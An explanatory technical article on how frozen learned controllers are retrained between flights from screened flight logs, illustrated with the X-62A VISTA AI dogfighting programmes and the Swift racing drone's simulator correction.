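# Offline retraining of learned control systems and the screening of flight data

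## How a frozen controller is retrained between flights

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that turns sensor readings into control commands. It is usually a neural network, and its parameters are set by training on data. On a small drone, it might take in height, speed, tilt and battery voltage fifty times a second and return a thrust command each time. Many learned controllers are frozen while they operate, meaning that their parameters do not change. A frozen controller still reacts to a gust, because the gust changes its inputs, but it does not learn from the gust. Between flights, engineers retrain the controller on the flight logs, usually with the help of a simulator, then test the new version and load it onto the vehicle. This repeated process is called the offline retraining cycle.

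The flight logs used for retraining contain bad flying as well as good. Records of crashes, near misses or faulty sensor readings can make the next version of the controller safer or more dangerous, depending on how the engineers handle them and what kind of training they use.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers in robotics usually train a policy in simulation during the design phase and then put it on the hardware. Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and shifts the policy towards those that earn more reward, has produced racing drones and walking four-legged robots. In the survey's table of what each family of methods can guarantee about the finished system's behaviour, the entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the vehicle is "none intrinsic". Assurance has to come from elsewhere,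 such as testing or a separate safety controller that takes over near a limit.

### From one version to the next

In *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory writes one turn of the cycle as four operations. In slightly simplified notation:

```
batch_k              =  Collect(π_k, plan_k)
D_k+1                =  D_k ∪ Curate(batch_k)
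(candidate, sim_k+1) =  TrainAndCalibrate(D_k+1, sim_k)
π_k+1                =  Accept(candidate, π_k; E)
```

Here π_k is the k-th version of the controller, D_k is the accumulated training data, sim_k is the current simulator, and E is a set of evaluation conditions excluded from all training.

The collect stage covers flying and logging. Because the controller's parameters stay fixed during a flight, every record comes from the same known function, which engineers can later rerun on the logged inputs. Sensor traces alone make a poor record. *RoboLineage* (2026), a proposal for tracking robot data across policy versions, also calls for recording the policy's identifier, the operator's interventions, the reason the run stopped, the synchronisation status of the sensor streams and the final decision about using the run.

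That decision is the screening step, Curate, in which a person or program drops, labels, reweights or keeps each piece of data. Some selection happens earlier, during upload. In the monograph's running example, an imagined fleet of robots that open office drawers uploads every pull in which an operator took over or the force left its expected range, but only a sample of the routine successes. The training set is therefore deliberately unbalanced before anyone screens it.

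Engineers then retrain the policy, and they may use the same batch of flights to correct the simulator. If they do, they cannot also use those flights as an independent check of the simulator's accuracy.

The accept step keeps the retrained candidate only if it beats the frozen old version in closed loop, where the controller's commands move the vehicle and the vehicle's motion determines the next inputs. Comparing a policy's outputs with recorded actions is cheaper but much less informative. In one robot-learning study that *Physical AI* cites, the training checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out data performed significantly worse than the checkpoint that succeeded most often when it ran. Real trials are expensive, so some teams combine them with simulated ones. A method called SureSim estimates the simulator's bias from a few paired trials, then corrects many simulated trials by that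 amount, which saves 20 to 25% of the hardware trials for a similar margin of error.

Each acceptance decision fits the controller a little more closely to the evaluation set E, so engineers have to refresh E from time to time. The average result can also improve even though the new version does worse in some situations that the old version handled. These regressions show up only if the test reports results for separate groups of conditions.

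A candidate that passes is loaded back onto the vehicle. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring "deployment efficiency", the number of distinct policies an algorithm deploys to collect data before it solves a task. They argued that this number matters because engineers must validate every new policy before it runs, and safety methods for neural networks often give no guarantee in practice. Their own algorithm needed 5 to 10 deployments on simulated walking and running tasks, while standard methods needed hundreds to millions. They didn't test it on a physical robot, but a procedure that updates its policy every few steps is better suited to a simulator than an aircraft, where each update would need validation.

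### One step of a flight log

A log is made up of transitions, each of which records one step. The table shows an invented example, a 0.02-second step from a drone coming in to land with a partly drained battery.

| Part of the transition | Logged value |
| --- | --- |
| State | height 0.60 m, falling at 1.60 m/s, tilt 12°, battery 14.1 V |
| Action | thrust at 64% of maximum |
| Next state | height 0.57 m, falling at 1.57 m/s |
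| Reward | 0.03, for three centimetres gained towards the pad |
| Safety cost | 1, for falling faster than 1 m/s below a height of 1 m |

The drone is braking at 1.5 m/s². It needs 0.85 m to stop but is only 0.60 m above the pad, so it will hit the pad at about 0.9 m/s. Suppose the controller was trained in a simulator that models the battery as full. For the same state and action, the simulator predicts a speed of 1.55 m/s after the step, which corresponds to a braking rate of 2.5 m/s² and a stopping distance of 0.51 m. The simulated drone therefore stops 9 cm above the pad.

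The invented error has a real counterpart. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that motor torque scales directly with battery voltage, and that simulators rarely include the battery because its voltage depends on load, temperature and age in ways that are hard to model. They keep apart the reality gap, meaning the differences between the simulated and the real environment, and the performance gap, meaning the difference in a given policy's results between the two:

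G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect. The loss of performance on moving to the real vehicle is what "sim-to-real gap" means here. It can be small even when the simulator is crude, provided that the policy tolerates the differences. It can also be large when the simulator is nearly right, because training may settle on behaviour that works only by exploiting the remaining errors.

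### Three routes back into training

The simplest way to use a log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. For each logged state s and action a, the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to shrink the difference between a and the policy's output π(s). It does not use the reward, cost or next state, so the hard landing becomes one more example of how to land, and the next version will tend to command 64% thrust in the same state. Deleting every rough flight also does harm, because some of them contain the recoveries that a policy needs after its own mistakes.

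A 2010 result of Ross and Bagnell, restated in *Physical AI*, limits how much worse a cloned policy can perform than its expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step in the states that the expert visits, and a flight lasts T steps, each with a loss of at most 1. One error can carry the vehicle into a state that no example covers, where the next action is likely to be worse, and in the worst case every remaining step has a high loss. There are T chances to err, and each error can affect up to T steps, so the excess loss can grow as εT² instead of εT. For a ten-second flight of 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, εT is 0.5 and εT² is 250. In a later method, DAgger, an expert labels the states that the vehicle reaches while the learner is at least partly in control. Under DAgger's assumptions, the excess loss grows only in proportion to T, multiplied by a factor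 for how much one wrong action adds to the loss when the expert flies the remaining steps, and this factor is large near the ground.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the rest of the transition. It learns a policy from a fixed set of logged transitions and their rewards, without new interaction, and many of its algorithms do so by estimating the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

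This is the reward expected after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. The hard landing now counts as evidence against the late braking that caused it, if the reward or the safety cost registers the impact. If the engineers drop the episode, nothing in the data shows that a fast, low descent is dangerous. If they keep it but reward only progress, the next version may dive harder. Even with correct rewards, value estimates can be badly wrong for actions that the logs seldom contain, a problem covered in a later section. *RL-100* (2025) applies this kind of learning to real robot arms in repeated rounds of improving the policy on the stored data, collecting new runs with it, merging them into the dataset and training again.

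The log can also serve as a set of measurements that correct the simulator, in which the next policy then trains. Engineers look for simulator parameters ξ, such as mass, drag or motor strength, that make the recorded motion likely. As Bayesian inference from the flights D,

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) p(ξ)

where p(ξ) carries what the datasheets already say. Where no setting of the parameters reproduces the flights, a residual model can fit the leftover difference. It makes no difference to this calculation whether the pilot, human or learned, flew well. The hard landing is valuable because it records thrust on a weak battery close to the ground, and a team that deletes it leaves the simulator too optimistic exactly there. Gentle flying is weak evidence by comparison: slow motion reveals little about how fast the motors respond, and different combinations of motor strength and payload can produce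 nearly the same trajectory.

### Three things that "unsafe data" can mean

Engineers may use "unsafe data" to mean quite different records. The most obvious are those with a bad outcome, such as a crash, a hard landing or an exceeded limit. But an outcome is poor evidence about the action just before it, because a gust can ruin a sound approach, and the action that caused the outcome may have come several seconds earlier.

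A bad action can also lead to a successful landing. With a fresh battery, the same late braking stops the drone just above the pad. The log shows a quick, successful landing, so a filter that keeps successful flights will keep this one. For behaviour cloning, this is arguably worse than including a crash, because someone is more likely to investigate a crash. In offline reinforcement learning, the lucky flight raises the estimated value of late braking unless a separate safety penalty applies to the descent. The flight does no harm when used to fit the simulator, because the drone really did move that way.

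The remaining case is a record that is false. A height sensor may read 0.6 m at a true height of 0.3 m, two data streams may fall out of sync, or someone may feed the drone a fake navigation signal or edit the file afterwards. A flight like this can look normal and still damage all three kinds of training. Even the simulator, which can be fitted to data from poor flying, becomes less accurate when the measurements are false. *Physical AI* warns that a learned correction may compensate for a calibration error elsewhere in the system and be mistaken for better physics. Testing the correction at speeds and loads outside the fitted data can expose this. *RoboLineage* guards against editing by storing a hash of the raw data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but a hash cannot show whether the sensor was wrong when it recorded the data.

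A single success flag cannot separate these cases. Engineers need to know the command the controller gave, the command the motors carried out, the events along the way and the outcome. Even then, they may need a replay in simulation to tell a good action with bad luck from a bad action with a normal result.

### Why each version leaves different logs

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the new controller encounters. Schoellig and colleagues call it a key challenge of offline reinforcement learning, where the learned policy may reach state-action combinations that the fixed dataset hardly covers. Retraining makes some shift unavoidable because a controller's actions affect which states come next. If the second version of the landing controller starts to brake at 1.5 m, it will seldom fly low and fast. It will spend more time hovering in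 its own downwash, where the first version recorded little data.

The new version then records its own flights. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes the policy from one cycle as the data generator for the next, and presents this mainly as a benefit because better policies can attempt harder tasks and collect better data. But this can also reduce the evidence of danger in the data. Once the second version stops diving, hard landings disappear from the new logs, and a team that retrained on recent flights alone would lose the examples from which the controller learned not to dive. The union in the second line of the cycle guards against this by adding new data to the old, though the old flights were recorded before the vehicle's motors and battery had aged.

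Flight data cannot include situations that have not yet occurred, whichever version of the controller is flying. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper, compares the wait for them to the coupon collector's problem. If there are 100 equally likely kinds of trouble and each flight shows one, seeing all of them takes about 520 flights on average, including 100 for the last kind alone. Real hazards are far from equally likely, so the rarest take much longer to appear, and flying a physical machine until they do is risky. The paper argues for tests that look for such cases before deployment.

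### Offline and online learning

Online learning, the alternative to this cycle, changes the controller's parameters during operation using incoming data. Offline learning keeps data collection and training separate from operation, so engineers can screen the data and test a fixed version before it flies. The version in the air stays the same until the next release. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that learned controllers for quadrotors, drones with four rotors, typically follow the offline pattern and that this limits their ability to adapt to changing conditions. An online learner can adapt during a flight. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) report adaptation to unseen disturbances within five seconds of training. However, nobody has tested the updated controller before it takes control. Some systems fall between the two approaches.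 In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of robots sends its runs and human corrections to a training process that keeps sending back updated versions. Reinforcement learning researchers also call training "online" when the algorithm can query a simulator, so a controller trained "online" in this sense may well be frozen when it flies.

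## AI agents updated between F-16 test flights

Since December 2022, learned controllers, which the programmes call AI agents, have flown a full-size fighter, and engineers have changed them between flights. The fighter, the X-62A VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and a recent upgrade also lets AI agents fly it.

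The first dogfighting agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents fought each other in simulated F-16s in August 2020, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew a real F-16 against simulated opponents. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. The ACE teams shared the aircraft with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which ran a separate programme called Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December.

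According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the ACE agents taught themselves through billions of simulated runs, with rewards for doing the right thing. Developers didn't train them on records of human dogfights. Shield AI, one of the four developers, describes its version of this training in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day, and the best of them met increasingly capable opponents. Before a live flight, an agent had to win more than 90% of its offensive matches, lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones, and pass tests on the aircraft's hardware.

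The agents had an easier task than a human pilot in one respect. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an ACE agent received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, instead of having to infer it from radar or camera data. It commanded the stick, rudder and throttle. The F-16 is unstable by design, so a conventional flight control system turns those commands into movements of the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft flyable. This probably narrowed the sim-to-real gap, since the agents never had to learn to stabilise the jet.

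The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the Air Force's own account, that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Hefron declined to say who won because the results are classified.

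### New versions within hours

Kohler also reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the aircraft depends on to fly safely over 21 test flights. The line count doesn't measure retraining, because a neural network's learned parameters are not lines of code, and retraining can change every one of them without altering a line. Kohler also doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them. The flight count is unsettled too, since Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights took place before the dogfights began.

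In AFRL's account, an unnamed AACO official says that the team can fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Shield AI describes a similar "fly-fix-fly" process in ACE, in which engineers refined agents from one flight to the next without waiting for the next formal test event. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reports that performance data from the flights goes back into the simulator, where the AI learns from it. These accounts fit the offline retraining cycle, with an unusually short time on the ground.

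Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and they loaded new ones from laptops beside the aircraft or, sometimes, after take-off, so the aircraft might land with a different controller from the one it took off with. Replacing one finished agent with another is not online learning. The detailed accounts describe training on the ground, and none mentions an agent that rewrote itself in the air. Hatch and Kozaitis's less detailed article, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, could suggest learning in flight, because it says VISTA can develop and test flying capabilities "in real-time using machine learning".

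Public accounts are much vaguer about what happened to the data. An update "based on flight data" could mean that engineers corrected the simulator and retrained the agent in it, changed the reward, adjusted a setting by hand, or picked a different agent they had already trained. No technical paper found so far explains which flight records the ACE or AACO teams returned to the simulator, how they screened them, or how they checked a new version for regressions. Most of the public record comes from the Air Force, DARPA and their contractors, all of whom have an interest in presenting the programmes as successful, and the press coverage relies heavily on interviews with people from the same organisations. The claim that updates took hours is plausible, but nobody outside the programmes has published a check of it or of whether the updated agents were safer.

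Shield AI gives one concrete example of an update. During early flights, pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied the closing speed to the distance from the opponent, and engineers added it as a constraint in training. The company doesn't publish the formula, but a common way to add such a rule is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

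```
new reward = old reward − w · max(0, v − v_max(d))
```

Here v is the closing speed, v_max(d) is the highest speed allowed at distance d, and w sets the size of the penalty. There is no penalty for an approach within the limit, and above it the penalty grows with speed.

The agent learned from simulated fights, not by imitating recorded flights, so deleting the aggressive approaches would have achieved nothing. They were useful because pilots could work out from them what the reward was missing. A penalty of this kind also applies to every later simulated approach, including those from distances and angles that nobody has flown. But the agent's behavior now depends on the pilots' rule, and if the rule is too strict, the next version may let opponents escape. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

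### Limits missing from the simulator

A more serious omission emerged before live flight. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules against overloading the aeroplane's structure until it broke.

The advantage this gave them follows from the physics of turning. The load factor n is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight, so a pilot in a 5 g turn feels five times as heavy as usual. In a level turn at speed V, the radius is

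R = V² / (g√(n² − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second, a 9 g turn has a radius of about 460 metres and a 12 g turn has a radius of about 340 metres. Suppose that the real structure can take 9 g. An agent in a simulator that permits 12 g and charges nothing for it can turn inside any opponent who respects the limit. Reinforcement learning will favour the tighter turn because it wins fights. Some of the agents' simulated victories may therefore have depended on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real F-16.

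The programme added the structural limits before the live flights. These limits had to come from what engineers already knew about the airframe. Flight logs could not have supplied them, since a safe test programme never flies the aircraft to the point of damage.

The teams also applied the rules human pilots follow when they practise dogfighting. Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, explains in *AI and Test Pilot Duke It Out in Aerial Dogfight* that these rules gave the teams benchmarks for measuring the agents. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the "knock-it-off" criteria for its flights. Such rules make some logs easier to label. If two aircraft pass within 900 feet of each other, they break the separation rule even if nothing else goes wrong, so engineers can assign a safety penalty without judging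 how close the aircraft came to a collision.

Training an agent to respect a limit makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the team testing another aircraft, the uncrewed XQ-58A, added further protections. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the preparations for its first flight under agents trained by reinforcement learning, in July 2023. The engineers trained the agents to stay within limits, clipped any command outside a fixed range, and disabled the agent if the aircraft went too fast, too slow, too high or too low. The analysis still found gaps. Clipping could not stop two commands that were acceptable separately but unsafe together. It also took no account of earlier commands, so it could not stop an oscillation that grew with each command. The altitude and speed bounds were hard to change, so the team could not test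 the automatic shut-off without flying the aircraft to its real limits.

### Safety pilots, trips and Guardrails

VISTA carries safety pilots who can disengage the agent independently of it. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

The aircraft also has an automatic system of "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to go badly at first and then slowly get better. Kohler does not say how many automatic trips occurred during the dogfights, so the unused switch does not show that the agents stayed clear of every limit.

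The AACO official credited the trips with allowing updated agents to fly within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. The safety case for each flight rested largely on the trip system, which stayed the same, so the teams did not have to prove each new agent safe from scratch. But the trips cannot detect every regression, because a new version could fly within all 200 limits and still make worse decisions than the old one. Approving a retrained controller for ordinary service is a different problem, which a later section covers.

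Safety trips also complicate the logs. After a trip, the safety system and the pilot recover the aircraft. If engineers fail to mark the handover, a training program may wrongly attribute the recovery to the agent's last command. The log also cannot show what would have happened without the trip. A later section covers retraining on such takeovers.

Some safety systems are meant to act before a complete handover is needed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyses a planned test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A separate system would monitor both aircraft and intervene to prevent a collision or a departure from the permitted airspace. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on VISTA of Guardrails, a filter that takes control gradually. The team completed 14 test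 points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew all of them and deliberately tried to break the limits.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now. In these tests, the manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter calculates a margin h, which is positive if the aircraft could complete the turn without breaking a limit and falls to zero when it only just could. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

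```
command = (1 − λ) · pilot command + λ · backup command
λ       = exp(−β · max(0, h))
```

The constant β sets how early the filter begins to act. When βh is 3, the backup has a weight of about 5%, and the pilot will hardly notice it. When βh is 0.7, the two have about equal weight. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In one test, the pilot tried to push the aircraft through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, although it bounced gently near the limits as control shifted back and forth. Guardrails clipped the load factor command to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load factor went outside those limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their model, which simplifies how the aircraft's actuators respond. The model also treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves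 out wind, so the mathematical guarantee applies exactly only to that simplified aircraft. The filter is also intended for AI pilots, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot.

Engineers who reuse flights like these need to keep the pilot's command, the filtered command and the measured response separate. Suppose the pilot commands 7 g and the filter passes on 4 g. To correct a simulator, engineers must pair the aircraft's motion with the 4 g command. If they pair it with the 7 g command, the simulated jet will respond too weakly. In behaviour cloning, the pilot's command would give the agent an example of the pull that the filter was there to prevent. In offline reinforcement learning, the hard pull will look harmless unless the reward function penalizes the intervention itself. The small overshoots are also worth keeping, because they measure an error in the aircraft model.

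### Have Remy and the negative-g turn

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. Participants told Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. This method, called domain randomisation, looks for a policy that does well on average over many versions of the simulator:

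maximise E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn at random

where J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected total reward in a simulator with parameters ξ. The first section described how flight logs can narrow ξ down to values that fit the real aircraft. Randomisation works the other way round: engineers make the range wide and hope that the real aircraft falls somewhere inside it. That allows them to start with little flight data, but it offers no protection against an effect that every version of the simulator leaves out.

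The best agents moved up from low-fidelity to medium- and then high-fidelity simulators. In the high-fidelity simulator, students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. This sequence can eliminate an agent that succeeds by exploiting a flaw in a crude simulator, if the better simulator doesn't share the flaw. At least five agents reached the final phase of about six live flights in the autumn. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back when the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded a safety parameter.

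Most manoeuvres were familiar, but one surprised the crew. 1st Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that to turn left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats, and the aircraft then went into a dive.

The manoeuvre makes sense in the simplified aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues used for Guardrails. With n for load factor, φ for bank angle (positive to the right), θ for pitch angle and V for speed, the model gives

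```
turn rate  = n · g · sin φ / (V · cos θ)
pitch rate = (g / V) · (n · cos φ − cos θ)
```

In an ordinary right bank, the load factor n and the bank angle φ are both positive, and the aircraft turns right. If the agent pushes until n is negative, the aircraft turns left and the pitch rate becomes strongly negative, so the nose drops. At 200 metres per second with the nose level, a bank of 60 degrees to the right and a load factor of −1 would turn the aircraft left at 2.4 degrees per second while the nose fell at 4.2 degrees per second. These numbers are illustrative, as the participants didn't publish the real ones. A pilot would normally avoid this because negative g is unpleasant, but a missile-evasion agent has no reason to avoid it unless the reward penalizes it or a limit prevents it.

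Dropping this log merely because the turn looked strange would be a mistake. The public account omits the load factor, whether the agent evaded the missile, and whether it exceeded a limit. Before judging the turn, engineers would need to compare the load, speed, height and engine readings with the aircraft's limits. If the turn exceeded any limit, the episode needs a safety penalty. If it exceeded none, its unfamiliarity is still a reason for review but not evidence of danger.

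The log is useful for correcting the simulator either way, provided that the sensors worked. Ordinary flying involves little negative g, so the aircraft model has had few checks in this part of the flight envelope. Offline reinforcement learning could use the episode with its true outcome and a penalty for any limit broken. Behaviour cloning calls for more caution, because the next version might learn from a single example to push the nose down in similar situations with less height to spare.

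If test pilots relabelled the turn with the action they would have taken, the next version would probably fly more conventionally. That would help in a formation, where other pilots need to anticipate what the agent will do, but it might also remove an effective way to escape a missile. The lower limit of 0.2 g in the Guardrails test would have blocked the turn. Without a crew to keep comfortable, an aircraft might not need so strict a limit, although its structure would still impose one.

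The missile was simulated even in the live flights, so they could show whether the real aircraft moved as predicted, but not whether a real missile would have missed. If the agent had learned to exploit an error in the missile model, the manoeuvre would have looked as successful over Edwards as in the simulator. Retraining on the flight log could then reinforce the agent's use of that error.

The participants agreed that Have Remy had achieved its purpose of showing that agents could carry over from simulation to flight. They did not judge it by the number of missiles evaded, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. In an announcement quoted by The Aviationist, Lockheed Martin reported more than 100 test points and said that engineers matched the agents' real behaviour in simulation and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the project had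 repeatedly flown and retrained the agents or had gone from training to flight only once. Lockheed Martin did not publish how much simulated and real behaviour differed before or after the updates.

### Live sensors and other F-16s

The VISTA flights of April 2026 changed what an agent receives as input. In a test called HAVE HEAT, an agent used data from an infrared pod tracking a live T-38 jet to steer VISTA into position to intercept the jet. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 successful AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights but does not give the number of attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated.

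Real sensor data makes the logs harder to interpret. ACE agents received the correct position of their opponent, but an agent that relies on an infrared sensor may make a reasonable turn based on a wrong position. Search notes that such sensors can lose a target when it has too little contrast with the sky. Engineers who scored the agent's action without checking the track could penalise it for a sensor fault. To distinguish sensor faults from agent errors, they need the true position of the T-38 from another source, recorded on the same clock.

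A parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, added an agent from an outside supplier. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, it also added enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The release does not include results for those rules.

AI agents are now being tested in F-16s other than VISTA. On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of a group that the Air Force and DARPA have converted under a programme called VENOM. An added kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement does not mention an automatic system like VISTA's safety trips.

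DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which will test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range. More aircraft will produce more flight data, but each log will be harder to interpret alone. If one agent turns late because another blocked its path, its own log may show only the late turn. Engineers will need the logs from all the aircraft, and the version of the agent that flew each one, before they can decide which behaviour to change.

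## Correcting a racing drone's simulator with its flight logs

The fighter programmes have not published how flight records changed their simulators. Researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel Labs have published this for Swift, a four-rotor racing drone that beat human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the flight data, the models fitted to it and the retraining that followed. The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Later drones have flown faster without some of the equipment that Swift's training needed.

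Swift's perception system combines a camera with motion sensors to estimate where the drone is. The estimate drifts, and the system corrects it whenever it detects the corners of a racing gate. The learned controller, a network with two layers of 128 neurons, receives this estimate, the position of the next gate and its own last command. It returns a total thrust and three rotation rates.

The team went through the cycle in five steps:

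1. They trained a first policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The reward favoured progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and smooth commands, with a penalty for crashing.
2. They flew this policy on the real track. A motion-capture system, which tracks a vehicle with external cameras, told the policy where the drone was. The drone recorded its own sensor data at the same time.
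3. They fitted residual models to two differences: between the drone's own position estimate and the motion-capture measurement, and between the simulated and the real acceleration.
4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy there for another 20 million steps.
5. They raced the resulting policy, now frozen, on onboard sensors alone.

Motion capture guided the drone in the second step, so the team could record the perception system's errors without those errors causing the drone to hit a gate.

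The correction used three full runs of the track, about 50 seconds of flight. The team took 800 to 1,000 samples from them for the acceleration model. Kaufmann and colleagues don't state how long the fine-tuning took, but at the speed of the original training, 20 million steps would take about ten minutes. The residual models only had to correct the simulator's remaining errors, since it already included the draining battery and predicted individual motor commands to within 1%.

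### Why the two errors needed different models

Suppose the drone's position estimate is 20 cm too far left at one point on the first lap and 20 cm too far right at the same point on the second. The average error is zero, so a model that returned the average would train the policy as if the estimate were perfect there. Adding fresh random noise at every step would not help much, because independent noise largely cancels out, while real drift persists from one moment to the next.

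The team therefore modelled perception errors with Gaussian processes, which describe a probability distribution over whole curves. In simplified form, and leaving out a noise term, the model assumes that the errors in two states z and z′ vary together according to

covariance(z, z′) = σ² · exp(−|z − z′|² / 2ℓ²)

σ sets the typical size of the error, and ℓ sets the distance over which errors stay similar. Errors in two states a distance ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at a distance of 3ℓ. The team fitted nine such models to the flights, one for each of the three components of position, velocity and attitude. They could then draw any number of plausible drift curves from the models and train the policy on them.

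The acceleration errors behaved differently. Kaufmann and colleagues found them largely deterministic: in the same state, with the same thrust, the simulator was wrong by about the same amount each time. An average is then a good prediction. The residual and the corrected simulator are

```
a_res       = a_measured − a_simulated
a_corrected = a_simulated + average a_res of the 5 nearest samples
```

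where "nearest" refers to the recorded combinations of state and commanded thrust. This is nearest-neighbour regression. Pan and colleagues, whose method for adapting within seconds in flight belongs to a later section, use the same subtraction but fit a small neural network to the result.

### Results in simulation and against human pilots

Kaufmann and colleagues compared the fine-tuned policy with three alternatives in simulation: a policy trained only in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. All of them completed the track when the simulated physics and position estimates were ideal, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic perception errors, only the fine-tuned policy could still complete a lap, and its lap time increased slightly.

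The team acknowledged that this comparison was not entirely fair, since only their policy had used real flight data. They then gave the three alternatives the same model of perception errors. All three got further round the track, but only Swift's policy completed it reliably. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the errors in the test came from the model the team had used to train Swift.

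They also tried a second round, in which they flew the fine-tuned policy on its onboard sensors, fitted new residuals and trained again. In simulation, the new policy's distance from the gate centres differed from the previous one's by 0.09 m on average, and its lap time by 0.02 seconds, so one correction seems to have been enough for this track.

The races are a better test, since the human pilots flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion and had a week to practise. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time. Of its 10 losses, 4 followed a collision with the opponent, 4 followed a collision with a gate, and in the other 2 it was slower.

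More accurate physics could not have prevented the collisions with opponents, because the policy had no input for the other drone's position. It also flew for the fastest expected time even when well ahead, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. Logs from the lost races could have helped the team find these omissions, but fixing them would have required a new input and a different reward. The gate collisions are harder to interpret because Kaufmann and colleagues do not separate perception errors from control errors in these races.

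### What happens if the hard turns are removed

Consider a hard turn in which the real drone's acceleration differs from the simulator's prediction by 1.5 m/s². If the error lasts for half a second, it displaces the drone by

½ × 1.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.19 m

Now suppose that an engineer screens the logs for safety and drops the flights with the hardest turns. In the remaining data, the average error is only 0.3 m/s². The nearest samples to any simulated hard turn now come from gentler flying, so the corrected simulator accounts for

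½ × 0.3 × 0.5² ≈ 0.04 m

About 0.15 m of the displacement is missing, so the next policy will learn a line through the turn that is off by that much and leave the turn with an unexpected speed error of 0.6 m/s. Testing the corrected simulator on the remaining flights would not reveal the problem, because the same turns are missing from those flights.

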